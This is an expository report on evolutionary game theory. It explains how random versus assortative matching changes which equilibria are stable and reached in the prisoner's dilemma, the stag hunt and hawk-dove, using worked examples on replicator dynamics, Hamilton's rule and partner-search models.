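# Random and assortative mixing in evolutionary games: how who meets whom changes which equilibria are stable and which are reached

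## Population games when everyone meets at random

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Biologists apply it to inherited behaviour, such as how hard an animal fights over food, and social scientists apply it to habits and norms that people pick up from one another. The players do not have to be rational or even know that they are playing a game. How much a strategy earns depends on whom its users meet, and most models assume that they meet at random.

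The assumption that players meet at random can decide the outcome. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Half of the population cooperates. If players meet at random, half of each player's partners are cooperators, so cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 2.5. Defectors become more common until hardly any cooperators remain. If players meet only their own kind, with the same payoffs, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1, and the population moves towards everyone cooperating.

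### Payoffs, shares and growth

A payoff matrix is a table of what a player earns for each combination of the player's own strategy and the partner's. Write U(i, j) for the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, and xⱼ for the share of strategy j, meaning the fraction of the population that uses it. Let p(j | i) be the chance that a user of i meets a user of j. The average payoff of strategy i is then

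V(i) = Σⱼ p(j | i) · U(i, j)

where the sum runs over all the strategies. Random matching is the special case in which p(j | i) = xⱼ for every i. Everybody then faces the same mixture of partners, whatever they play themselves, and the formula shrinks to V(i) = Σⱼ xⱼ · U(i, j). Any departure from this is assortment, positive when players meet their own strategy more often than its share and negative when they meet it less often. The usual measure in two-strategy games is the index of assortativity, α, the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector does (two chances that Sobkowicz, in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, treats separately for each kind of player); it is 0 under random matching and 1 when like meets only like.

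The general formula has a counterpart in the theory of rational choice. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whereas other theories use a probability that is the same for every act. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1994) argued that Jeffrey's framework is the correct one for evolutionary games in which strategies and partners correlate.

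Random matching gives cooperators and defectors nearly the same chance of meeting a cooperator only when the population is large. In a group of ten with five cooperators, a cooperator who draws a partner at random from the other nine meets a cooperator with probability 4/9, and a defector does so with probability 5/9, because nobody can draw themselves. Among a million players the difference is negligible.

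The usual rule for how shares change is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average V̄:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (V(i) − V̄)

With two strategies and x as the share of the cooperative one, this becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V_C − V_D), where V_C and V_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the equation from a rule about generations: a strategy's next share is its present share times its fitness, divided by average fitness. Give every player in the opening example a fitness of 1 before play starts. Cooperators then have fitness 2.5, defectors 3.5 and the average player 3, so the cooperators' share drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2.5/3, or about 0.42, in one generation. When such steps are small, a differential equation approximates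 them. (The encyclopedia's version keeps the division by average fitness, which alters the speed of change and not its direction.)

The replicator equation also describes imitation, without genetic inheritance. It follows if each player occasionally picks someone at random, compares their payoffs from the last round, and copies the other person's strategy if it did better, with a probability proportional to the difference. Players therefore draw two people at random, one to play with and one to copy, but the random matching assumption applies only to the choice of whom to play with.

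### Three games solved

Three games cover most of what can happen with two strategies. In each, x is the share of the population that plays the cooperative strategy, which is to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, hunt stag in the stag hunt, and play dove in hawk-dove.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate against a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
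| Defect against a cooperator | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Cooperator's average payoff, random matching | 3x | 4x | x |
| Defector's average payoff, random matching | 1 + 3x | 3 | 3x − 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator at every value of x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x) and cooperation declines whenever both strategies are present. From 99 per cent cooperators, the share falls to one half at time 4.6 and 1 per cent at time 9.2. Average earnings, which equal 1 + 2x, fall from nearly 3 to nearly 1, even though the strategy that spreads always earns more than the other. All-defect is stable, since the population returns to it after a small disturbance. All-cooperate is also a state of rest, but only because the replicator dynamics cannot create a strategy that nobody uses. If even one player in a thousand defects, the population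 moves to all-defect.

Defection wins here because it strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it earns more whatever the partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ethan Akin's 1980 theorem that the replicator dynamics eliminates every strictly dominated strategy in the long run if all strategies are present at the start. The theorem depends on random matching. When individuals met only their own type, cooperation took over even though it is strictly dominated.

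The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them could run off after a hare. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), hunting hare earns 3 whatever anyone else does, hunting stag with a partner earns 4, and hunting stag alone earns nothing. If a share x of the population hunts stag and everyone meets at random, stag hunters earn 4x on average, so they do better than hare hunters only when x is above three quarters. Their share therefore rises from 80 per cent, where they earn 3.2, and falls from 70 per cent, where they earn 2.8.

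So the game has two stable states, all-stag and all-hare, and the mix at x = 3/4 is the tipping point between them. The starting mixes from which the population ends at a given stable state form that state's basin of attraction; all-hare has the mixes below 3/4 and all-stag the mixes above. Label the four payoffs a, b, c and d in the order of the table. The tipping point of any game of this type lies at

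x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

which here is 3/(1 + 3).

Equilibrium selection is the problem of which of several equilibria a population reaches. The stag hunt is the standard example because two reasonable criteria select different equilibria. All-stag is payoff-dominant, since it pays everyone 4 where all-hare pays 3. All-hare is risk-dominant, since against a population split half and half, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so a player with no idea what others will do is better off hunting hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's original definition of risk dominance gives the same answer. As Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) describe it in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, one multiplies what each of the two players would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. A player who abandons all-stag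 loses 1, and one who abandons all-hare loses 3, so the products are 1 and 9. In a two-strategy game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin, because d − b exceeds a − c exactly when the tipping point lies above one half.

Under the replicator dynamics, the equilibrium a population reaches depends on where it starts. Skyrms observes that a population near all-hare always returns to all-hare. Chance variation could move it away, but models with a small, persistent rate of random mistakes also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a passage from *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), reproduced in *Evolution and the low road to Nash*, John Maynard Smith wrote that one must allow for the state of the ancestral population when a game has several evolutionarily stable strategies. The sizes of the basins of attraction also depend on how individuals learn.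 According to *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, a basin can be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another. This problem mostly disappears with only two strategies, since any rule under which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads has the same tipping point.

Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the same two partners are likely to play again. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and there is a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Some players always defect, while others cooperate until their partner first defects, then defect for good. Over the whole encounter the payoffs become 7.5, 4, 7 and 5, and the formula above gives a tipping point of 2/3. Repetition makes cooperation stable once it is common, but a population of defectors remains stable too.

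Hawk-dove is a contest over a resource. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, a dove retreats from a hawk, and two doves share. The table shows the payoffs when the resource is worth 2 and an injury reduces the payoff by 4, so that two hawks earn (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each on average. If x is the share of doves, doves earn x and hawks earn 3x − 1, which are equal at x = 1/2. Hawks earn more than doves and increase when they are less than half the population, and they earn less and decrease when they are more than half. The population therefore settles at half hawks from any mixed start. In general, the hawks' share under random matching is the value of the resource divided by the loss from injury, as long as the loss is larger than the value. At half hawks everyone earns 1/2 on average, which is half of what they would earn in a population of only doves.

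Under random matching, the payoff gap V_C − V_D equals (a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x). This is linear in x, so it changes sign at most once, and its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine which of the three outcomes occurs. The gap is always negative in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it is negative when cooperators are rare and positive when they are common, and in hawk-dove it is positive when they are rare and negative when they are common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) distinguishes four scenarios for two-strategy games. The fourth is the special case in which both strategies always earn the same payoff, so selection has no effect.

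### Stability against newcomers

There is a shortcut that avoids the differential equation. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, set out the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which he and George Price had introduced the year before to explain why animals so often settle conflicts by display. Imagine that all the incumbents use strategy σ and a few newcomers use μ. The strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other μ, one of two things holds:

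- U(σ, σ) > U(μ, σ), or
- U(σ, σ) = U(μ, σ) and U(σ, μ) > U(μ, μ).

The incumbents must do better against incumbents than the newcomers do, and how each does against newcomers matters only if there is a tie. This ordering assumes random matching. If newcomers make up one player in a thousand and meet partners at random, 999 of every thousand partners are incumbents, so what newcomers would earn from each other hardly affects their average payoff.

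Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma because a defector earns 1 against defectors, while a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation is not stable, because a defector earns 4 against cooperators, who earn 3 against each other. Hunting hare and hunting stag are both stable, but a population of hare hunters can resist stag hunters up to a share of 3/4, while a population of stag hunters can resist hare hunters only up to 1/4. In hawk-dove, neither pure strategy is stable, but playing hawk half the time is. This mixed strategy needs the tie-breaking condition because hawks, doves and half-hawks all earn 1/2 against it. It meets the condition because it earns −1/2 against a hawk, where another hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a dove, where another dove would earn 1. The result can describe either a population of identical players who randomise or a population that is half hawks.

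### Why random matching became the default, and who doubted it

Random matching is a common assumption partly because it is simple. The list of shares fully describes the population, and in a two-strategy game that list is a single number. Any other matching pattern requires an extra function that gives p(j | i) at every mix, and the modeller has to justify its shape. The approximation also holds up in models that represent individuals explicitly. In one scheme examined in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), players take new places on a random network at every step, play their neighbours, and compare payoffs with one of them. As the population becomes very large, the long-run outcomes match those of the replicator dynamics.

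A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis justified the idea in two ways. One involved rational players who know the whole game. The other, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, involved large populations whose members learn from experience which strategies do well, and a typical play of the game had "n participants selected at random from the n populations". At the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist Jörgen Weibull pointed out that this passage had been largely unknown until recently and that evolutionary biologists had later arrived at the same picture independently.

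The argument depends on random matching. A player who meets random members of a population that is half hawks has the same expected payoff as a player whose single opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between hawk and dove, so results about mixed strategies carry over to population shares. Weibull gives several such results for a broad family of imitation rules that includes the replicator dynamics. For example, every dynamically stable state is a Nash equilibrium, and so is any state the population converges to from a start with all strategies present. Some Nash equilibria are unstable, such as the mix at 3/4 in the stag hunt, where any small deviation drives the population further away. Without random matching, even a stable state may not be a Nash equilibrium. In the opening example, universal cooperation was stable when like met like, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's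 dilemma.

Biologists had reason to doubt that animals meet at random before evolutionary game theory existed. Many animals live close to where they were born and deal mostly with kin, who tend to carry the same genes and so behave alike. W. D. Hamilton's work on kin selection in the 1960s made this precise. Hamilton's rule, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* restates, is that a gene for cooperating spreads if the cost to the cooperator is less than the benefit to the recipient times their relatedness, the probability that the two carry copies of the gene inherited from a common ancestor. The rule applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma above, where a cooperator gives up 1 to give the partner 3. Cooperation spreads between full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, because 1 is less than 3 × 1/2, but not between first cousins, whose relatedness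 is 1/8. By the late 1970s biologists were also studying hawk-dove contests between relatives, where hawks meet other hawks more often than they would at random, and they disagreed over how to calculate the stable state. Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza then put assortative meeting directly into a model of cooperation.

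## When a fixed share of meetings is with one's own kind

In 1982 Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza described a population in which a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability α and a random member of the population with probability 1 − α. The random partner may happen to use the same strategy too. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, call this the two-pool process and note that most later models of assortment in population games are variations on it. In symbols,

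p(i | i) = α + (1 − α)xᵢ, and p(j | i) = (1 − α)xⱼ for every other strategy j.

In a population of 1,000 with 300 cooperators and α = 0.2, a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and a defector meets one with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The difference between these probabilities, the index of assortativity, is 0.2, and it equals α whatever the share of cooperators. The meetings also balance, because 56 per cent of the 300 cooperators meet defectors and 24 per cent of the 700 defectors meet cooperators, which is 168 people in each case.

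That balance holds whenever everyone has exactly one partner. If a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability p, and a defector meets one with probability q, then counting the mixed pairs from both sides gives x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q. Combining this with α = p − q gives p = α + (1 − α)x and q = (1 − α)x, as Sobkowicz shows in restating the algebra. So with two strategies and one partner each, any process that keeps α constant has the same meeting probabilities as the two-pool process, however the pairs form.

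### Where the model comes from

The idea started with Hamilton's work on relatives, and Alger and Weibull (2013) cite the biologist Alan Grafen's 1979 work among the studies that developed it. If two relatives have a relatedness of 1/4, the partner shares the gene by descent with probability 1/4, and otherwise the partner's gene is effectively a random draw from the population. This is the two-pool process with α = 1/4. Grafen made this equivalence explicit, and *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) builds on it.

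Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza extended the idea beyond kin. They distinguished structural assortment, where players with different strategies live among different potential partners (for example, because offspring settle near their parents), from selective assortment, where a player chooses a partner from several candidates. They interpreted the fixed-α model as a case of structural assortment.

The name "index of assortativity" comes from the economist Theodore Bergstrom. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom 2003) considers players who are hardwired to cooperate or defect, and calculates the index, α, for relatives who inherit their behaviour genetically or culturally. For example, α is constant if parents pair up at random and each child copies one parent, picked at random. Two siblings then copy the same parent half the time and two unrelated people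 otherwise, so α is 1/2 whatever the share of cooperators. If each child copies a parent only 80 per cent of the time and a random adult otherwise, both siblings copy a parent with probability 0.64 and the same parent with probability 0.32, so α falls to 0.32.

In pairwise matching, the index also equals an older quantity from genetics, Sewall Wright's F-statistic, or coefficient of inbreeding. Izquierdo and colleagues credit the proof to Bergstrom, in the 2003 paper and in *Measures of Assortativity* (2013). F is the correlation between partners' scores when a cooperator is scored as 1 and a defector as 0. The covariance between the scores is xp − x², which equals αx(1 − x), and the variance of one score is x(1 − x), so the correlation is α. Anyone with a list of pairs and their behaviour can therefore estimate α as they would any other correlation.

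### Random matching in a changed game

Under the two-pool process the average payoff of strategy i is

V(i) = αU(i, i) + (1 − α) Σⱼ xⱼU(i, j).

Because the shares add up to 1, the term αU(i, i) can go inside the sum:

V(i) = Σⱼ xⱼ [αU(i, i) + (1 − α)U(i, j)].

This is the random-matching formula with different payoffs. A population with assortment α playing the game U behaves exactly like a randomly matched population in which strategy i earns αU(i, i) + (1 − α)U(i, j) against strategy j. Each strategy's payoff against itself stays the same, and its payoffs against other strategies move towards that value.

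All results for random matching therefore apply to the changed game. In the prisoner's dilemma with α = 1/2, two cooperators still earn 3 each and two defectors still earn 1 each, but when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator now earns 1.5 and the defector 2.5. Cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so by Akin's theorem the defectors die out, as the cooperators did in the original game. Stable states are still Nash equilibria, but of the changed game.

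Iyer and Killingback derive the same equivalence but prefer to leave the payoffs unchanged and let α affect the average payoff, because the changed payoffs have no clear meaning. For example, no cooperator ever receives 1.5 from a meeting. That is the average of the 0 it gets from meeting a defector and the 3 it gets from meeting another cooperator.

### The three games again

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 3α + 3(1 − α)x and defectors earn 1 + 3(1 − α)x. Cooperators therefore have an advantage of 3α − 1 whatever the value of x. From any mixed start, defection takes over if α is below 1/3 and cooperation takes over if α is above 1/3. With α = 1/2, cooperators rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in 18.4 units of time, twice as long as they took to fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent under random matching.

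This is Hamilton's rule with α in place of relatedness, as in Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's model. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* lists several such rules. Fletcher and Doebeli's version replaces relatedness with the chance that a cooperator receives help minus the chance that a defector does, and this difference is again the index of assortativity. Kinship can satisfy the rule, and so can anything else that makes cooperators meet cooperators often enough.

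In the stag hunt, stag hunters earn 4α + 4(1 − α)x and hare hunters earn 3 regardless, so the tipping point is

x* = (3/4 − α)/(1 − α).

Under random matching, a population with 70 per cent stag hunters moves to all-hare. With α = 0.2 the tipping point is just under 69 per cent, so the same population moves to all-stag. At α = 1/2 the tipping point is one half, and for higher α hunting stag is the risk-dominant choice in the changed game. At α = 3/4 all-hare stops being stable, because a few stag hunters then meet each other in three quarters of their hunts and earn 3 on average, as much as hare hunters.

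In hawk-dove, assortment hurts hawks because it makes them fight each other. Equal earnings now require a hawk share of

1/2 − α/(1 − α),

where the first term is the hawk share under random matching. The hawk share is 1/4 at α = 0.2, and it reaches zero at α = 1/3. Average earnings are (1 + 3α)/2 up to that point, so they rise from 0.5 under random matching to 0.8 at α = 0.2 and to 1 when the last hawks disappear.

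| α | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperators' lead | Stag hunt: tipping point | Hawk-dove: share of hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

### When benefits do not add up

The clean switch at α = 1/3 depends on a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma used so far. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3 whatever the partner does. Call the four payoffs a, b, c and d as before, in the order of the earlier table (both cooperate, cooperate against a defector, defect against a cooperator, both defect). The payoff gap, which Sobkowicz also writes out, is

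V_C − V_D = αa + (1 − α)b − d + (1 − α)(a + d − b − c)x.

The last term vanishes when a + d = b + c, as it does for a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. Otherwise the gap depends on the share of cooperators, and there are two thresholds instead of one. Cooperators can increase when rare if α is above (d − b)/(a − b), and all-cooperate is stable if α is above (c − a)/(c − d).

If a defector earns 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators can increase from a low share once α passes 1/3, but all-cooperate is stable only once α passes 1/2. Between these values, cooperators and defectors coexist. At α = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators, compared with none under random matching.

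Now suppose a defector earns 3.5 against a cooperator. All-cooperate becomes stable at α = 0.2, and all-defect remains stable until α = 1/3. Between those values the prisoner's dilemma behaves like a stag hunt. At α = 0.25, for example, cooperation spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already cooperates. So moderate assortment can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem or into something like hawk-dove, depending on whether the payoff of cooperating relative to defecting is higher or lower when the partner also cooperates.

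Hamilton's rule takes more care to apply in these games, because the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the partner does. When a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 and gives the partner 3, while cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives the partner 4. In a population of nearly all cooperators, cooperation holds at α = 0.6, because a rare defector earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 and the cooperators earn 3. Applying the rule with only the cost and benefit of meeting a cooperator, since almost everyone is one, would wrongly require 3α to be greater than 2.

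Van Veelen's *The replicator dynamics with n players and population structure* (2011) shows that inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness, gives the right direction of change when the effects of cooperating add up, but can give the wrong one when they do not. If cost and benefit are defined by a statistical regression across the whole population, the inclusive fitness rule always gives the right direction. But the cost and benefit then change as the mix of strategies changes, so the rule no longer gives a threshold that can be calculated in advance from the payoffs.

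Iyer and Killingback derived the conditions that replace Hamilton's rule in two games where benefits are not additive. In the snowdrift game, a relative of hawk-dove, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift that either can clear, and they split the work if both shovel. If ρ is the cost of clearing the road divided by the benefit of getting home, everyone ends up shovelling when α is above ρ/2. With ρ = 0.75, 40 per cent of players shovel under random matching, 73 per cent shovel at α = 0.25, and all shovel when α is above 0.375.

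In the other game, two people share a rowing boat, and rowing alone achieves much less than half of what rowing together does. Here the α needed for everyone to end up rowing depends on how many players row at the start. With a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.2, α has to be above 0.2 if half the players row at the start, and above 0.47 for everyone to end up rowing from any mixed start. Simulations of 10,000 players who copied more successful players agreed closely with these predictions, and a different copying rule gave essentially the same outcomes.

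### Strategies that vary by degree

Players can often choose how much to cooperate as well as whether to. Iyer and Killingback studied this by letting everyone invest the same amount x and asking whether a few newcomers who invest a slightly different amount y would do better. With π(y, x) for the payoff of investing y against a partner who invests x, the newcomers' advantage is

απ(y, y) + (1 − α)π(y, x) − π(x, x).

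If slightly larger investments do better, the population's investment creeps up, and it stops where no small change pays.

In the continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma, an investment costs the giver and benefits only the partner. If cost and benefit are both proportional to the investment, investment evolves to the maximum or to zero, depending on whether α exceeds the threshold given by Hamilton's rule. The threshold disappears if the first small investment costs almost nothing. With a cost of x² and a benefit of 2x − x², the population settles at an investment of α/(1 + α), which is 0.2 at α = 0.25 and 1/3 at α = 0.5. Some cooperation evolves at any positive α, but none evolves under random matching. The best common investment is 0.5, which the population reaches only when individuals always meet their own kind.

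In the continuous snowdrift game under random matching, the population first converges on a moderate investment and then splits into people who invest a lot and people who invest little or nothing, which biologists call evolutionary branching. In one of Iyer and Killingback's examples, the investment the population converges on rises from 0.25 at α = 0 to 0.75 at α = 0.2, and above α = 0.2 the population no longer splits. They found the same pattern in a game of overusing a shared resource. Consumption falls from 2 units at α = 0 to about 0.7 at α = 0.3, and the split disappears at about that value of α.

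In the snowdrift case, meeting one's own kind penalises extremes because the benefit depends on the pair's total investment, with diminishing returns. When two unusually high investors meet, the total overshoots by twice as much as when one of them meets an average player, and most of the extra effort is wasted. When two low investors meet, the total falls short by twice as much. Iyer and Killingback suspect that assortment penalises extremes well beyond the games they studied. It does not always lead to moderate investment, though. With other cost and benefit functions, a population that starts at an investment of 0.3 goes to zero if α is below about 0.13 and to the maximum if α is above it, much as in the stag hunt.

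Under random matching, a population of half hawks and half doves is interchangeable with a population of identical players who each play hawk half the time. Under the same formula, the two differ when matching is assortative. With α = 0.2, a population of pure hawks and pure doves settles at one quarter hawks, but if the probability of playing hawk can vary by degree, identical players settle on playing hawk one third of the time. The results differ because a pure hawk always fights when it meets its own kind, while two players who each play hawk a third of the time fight in only one meeting out of nine.

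The mixture of pure types can also be invaded. Everyone in it earns 0.8, while newcomers who play hawk a third of the time earn 0.89, so they spread. At α = 1/3, pure hawks die out, but randomisers still play hawk a quarter of the time. With assortment, then, the predicted amount of fighting depends on whether individuals can randomise and on what counts as one's own kind.

### When α is not constant

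A constant α is convenient, but few processes produce one. *Models of Assortative Matching* (Bergstrom 2012) compares the model that corresponds to Wright's F with one in which people encounter each other at random but are more likely to pair up with their own type. Suppose that people always pair up when they encounter their own type, and do so half the time when they encounter the other type. Among those who pair up, α is 1/3 when half the population cooperates and 0.13 when a tenth does.

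Partner choice by appearance has a similar effect. In Bergstrom's 2003 paper, players carry a label that is usually but not always right, and apparent cooperators pair only with apparent cooperators. Suppose the label is right 90 per cent of the time for both types and 10 per cent of the population cooperates. Correctly labelled cooperators then make up 9 per cent of the population and mislabelled defectors another 9 per cent, so half of the apparent cooperators are defectors. The index is 0.39, compared with 0.64 when half the population cooperates, and it falls to zero as the share of cooperators approaches zero or one.

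In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn more than defectors only where the index exceeds 1/3, which happens when cooperators make up between 7.6 and 92.4 per cent of the population. All-defect is stable, and so is a mix with 92.4 per cent cooperators. With a constant α, the population in this game always ends up all-cooperate or all-defect. Sobkowicz then changed one assumption, letting cooperators, who know their own type, refuse apparent defectors even when they are themselves labelled as defectors. The index then approaches 0.8 as defectors become rare, and all-cooperate becomes stable.

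The constant-α formula gives players a chance α of meeting their own strategy even at a mix where nobody uses it, which matters for newcomers. It also cannot describe a steady tendency to meet the other kind, because a negative α can produce negative probabilities. With α = −0.2 and a strategy share of 0.1, the chance of meeting one's own strategy is −0.2 + 1.2 × 0.1 = −0.08. Izquierdo and colleagues studied ways to fix this and found that payoffs could then jump at certain mixes.

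The index can also be misleading when players do not all have exactly one partner. If half the population uses each strategy, and users of the first meet their own kind 70 per cent of the time and users of the second 40 per cent, the index is +0.1, even though users of the second strategy meet their own kind less often than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

In groups larger than two, payoffs can depend on how the partners' strategies are related to each other, as well as on the index of assortativity, α. Suppose that a hunt succeeds only if all three members of a party hunt stag, and that 30 per cent of players do. With α = 0.2, each partner of a stag hunter is a stag hunter with probability 0.44. If the two partners always use the same strategy as each other, the hunt succeeds 44 per cent of the time, and if their strategies are independent, it succeeds 19 per cent of the time.

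Van Veelen's version of the replicator dynamics therefore starts from how a population divides into groups. Constant relatedness is an extra assumption, which van Veelen considers reasonable where players recognise their kin. Jensen and Rigos (2018), in *Evolutionary games and matching rules*, allow any finite number of strategies and any rule that assigns a population to groups. Several results for random matching still hold in this setting. Jensen and Rigos also prove that, for any fixed payoffs, some matching rule has an equilibrium that gives the highest possible average payoff. In the hawk-dove game above, the two-pool process with α = 1/3 is such a rule, because everyone ends up a dove and earns 1.

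## Whether rare newcomers meet one another

A population in which everyone uses the same strategy is stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy earn less than the incumbents. What the newcomers earn depends on how often they meet each other, which differs between the models described so far. Under random matching, newcomers who make up one millionth of the population meet each other in about one in a million of their encounters. In the two-pool process, a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability at least α, however few there are.

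### Two tests for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose that nearly everyone defects, and let m be the chance that a rare cooperator meets another cooperator. Cooperators then earn 3m on average. If everyone has one partner, cooperators are too rare for most defectors to meet one, so defectors earn about 1 on average. Full defection is therefore unstable if m is above 1/3.

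Now suppose that nearly everyone cooperates, and let m be the chance that a rare defector meets another defector. Cooperators earn 3. A defector earns 1 from another defector and 4 from a cooperator, for an average of 4 − 3m. Full cooperation is therefore stable if m is above 1/3.

α had to pass these thresholds in the two-pool process, and with other payoffs they can differ from each other in the same way. But the chance that rare cooperators meet each other is separate from the chance that rare defectors do, and a matching process can raise one while leaving the other at zero.

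The same tests apply to the other two games, with the same thresholds as for α. All-hare falls above three quarters, and all-dove holds above one third. All-stag holds no matter whom rare hare hunters meet, because hare hunters earn 3 from anyone.

Under random matching, m, the chance that a rare newcomer meets another, is zero. This is why Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, could state that any mixed population ends in full defection if meetings are random and never repeated, and that no rare mutant can then do better. They treated how cooperation starts among defectors as a separate problem from how it survives once common. Repeated meetings make it much easier for cooperation to start, but rare cooperators must still sometimes meet one another. Suppose that each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and that cooperators defect for good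 once their partner has defected. Over a whole encounter, two cooperators earn 30 each on average, two defectors earn 10 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns 9. Rare cooperators do better than defectors if 30m + 9(1 − m) is more than 10, so m has to be above 1/21, which is a small chance but more than random matching gives.

The two-pool process sets m to α in both tests, even as the newcomers' share approaches zero. Izquierdo and colleagues consider this probably its main drawback, and a single newcomer cannot meet another. However, stability depends on what happens when newcomers are few, and kinship can keep m well above zero then, because a gene that is extremely rare in a country can be common in one family. If one parent carries a single copy of a rare dominant gene for cooperating, each child inherits it with probability 1/2, so each of a carrier's siblings also has it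 with probability 1/2, however rare the gene is in the country.

With other sources of assortment, cooperators' chance of meeting each other falls towards zero as they become rare. If cooperators are ten times as likely to pair up with a given cooperator as with a given defector, that chance is 10x/(10x + 1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators in the population. It is 53 per cent when a tenth of the population cooperates and 1 per cent when one player in a thousand does. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise each other or because they like the same habitat. That is right for a given mix of strategies and given meeting chances, but the mechanisms differ in how those chances change as altruists become rare.

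### Searching among several candidates

Izquierdo and colleagues based their main model on selective assortment, a form of partner choice that Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza had described for two strategies, and extended it to any number of strategies. A player sees the strategies of k randomly drawn candidates and picks one that shares its own. If none does, it picks any of them. With k = 1, matching is random.

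A cooperator fails to find a cooperator only if all k candidates defect, so

p(C | C) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ, and p(C | D) = xᵏ.

When cooperators are rare, their chance of meeting each other is about kx, which goes to zero with x for every k. If one player in a thousand cooperates, a cooperator has to look at 406 candidates before its chance of finding another passes 1/3. Rare defectors have the same difficulty finding each other among cooperators. Both tests therefore give the same results as under random matching, and every pure state (one in which everyone uses the same strategy) keeps the stability it has there. Izquierdo and colleagues show this for any number of strategies whenever the pure state is either a strict equilibrium (a player who deviates alone does worse) or not an equilibrium. It also holds under other rules of change, including imitation rules under which strategies with higher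 payoffs spread.

In this model, the newcomers' chance of meeting each other falls to zero as their share goes to zero, because nobody can meet a strategy that nobody uses and payoffs change continuously as the mix of strategies changes.

Away from the pure states, partner search changes a great deal. In the prisoner's dilemma cooperators earn 3 − 3(1 − x)ᵏ and defectors earn 1 + 3xᵏ, so the cooperators' lead is

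2 − 3[xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ].

At k = 1 the bracket equals 1 and the lead is −1, as before. For larger k, cooperators and defectors earn the same where xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ = 2/3. With k = 2 this becomes x(1 − x) = 1/6, so x = 0.21 or x = 0.79. Cooperators earn more than defectors between these two mixes and less outside them. So 0.21 is a tipping point, below which the population returns to all-defect, and 0.79 is a stable mix in which everyone earns 2.87. With two candidates instead of one, a large majority of cooperators can therefore persist in a game where random matching leaves none.

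With k = 10 the tipping point is 0.04 and the stable mix is 0.96. Full cooperation is still unstable, because the first defector meets only cooperators and earns 4. As defectors become more common, they meet each other more often, and their earnings drop until they stop spreading at about 4 per cent.

In the stag hunt, hare hunters earn 3 and stag hunters earn 4 − 4(1 − x)ᵏ, so the tipping point is where (1 − x)ᵏ = 1/4. It is 3/4 under random matching, 1/2 at k = 2 and about 0.13 at k = 10. The two-pool process with α = 1/2 also lowers it to 1/2. All-hare remains stable for every k, but it loses stability under the two-pool process at α = 3/4.

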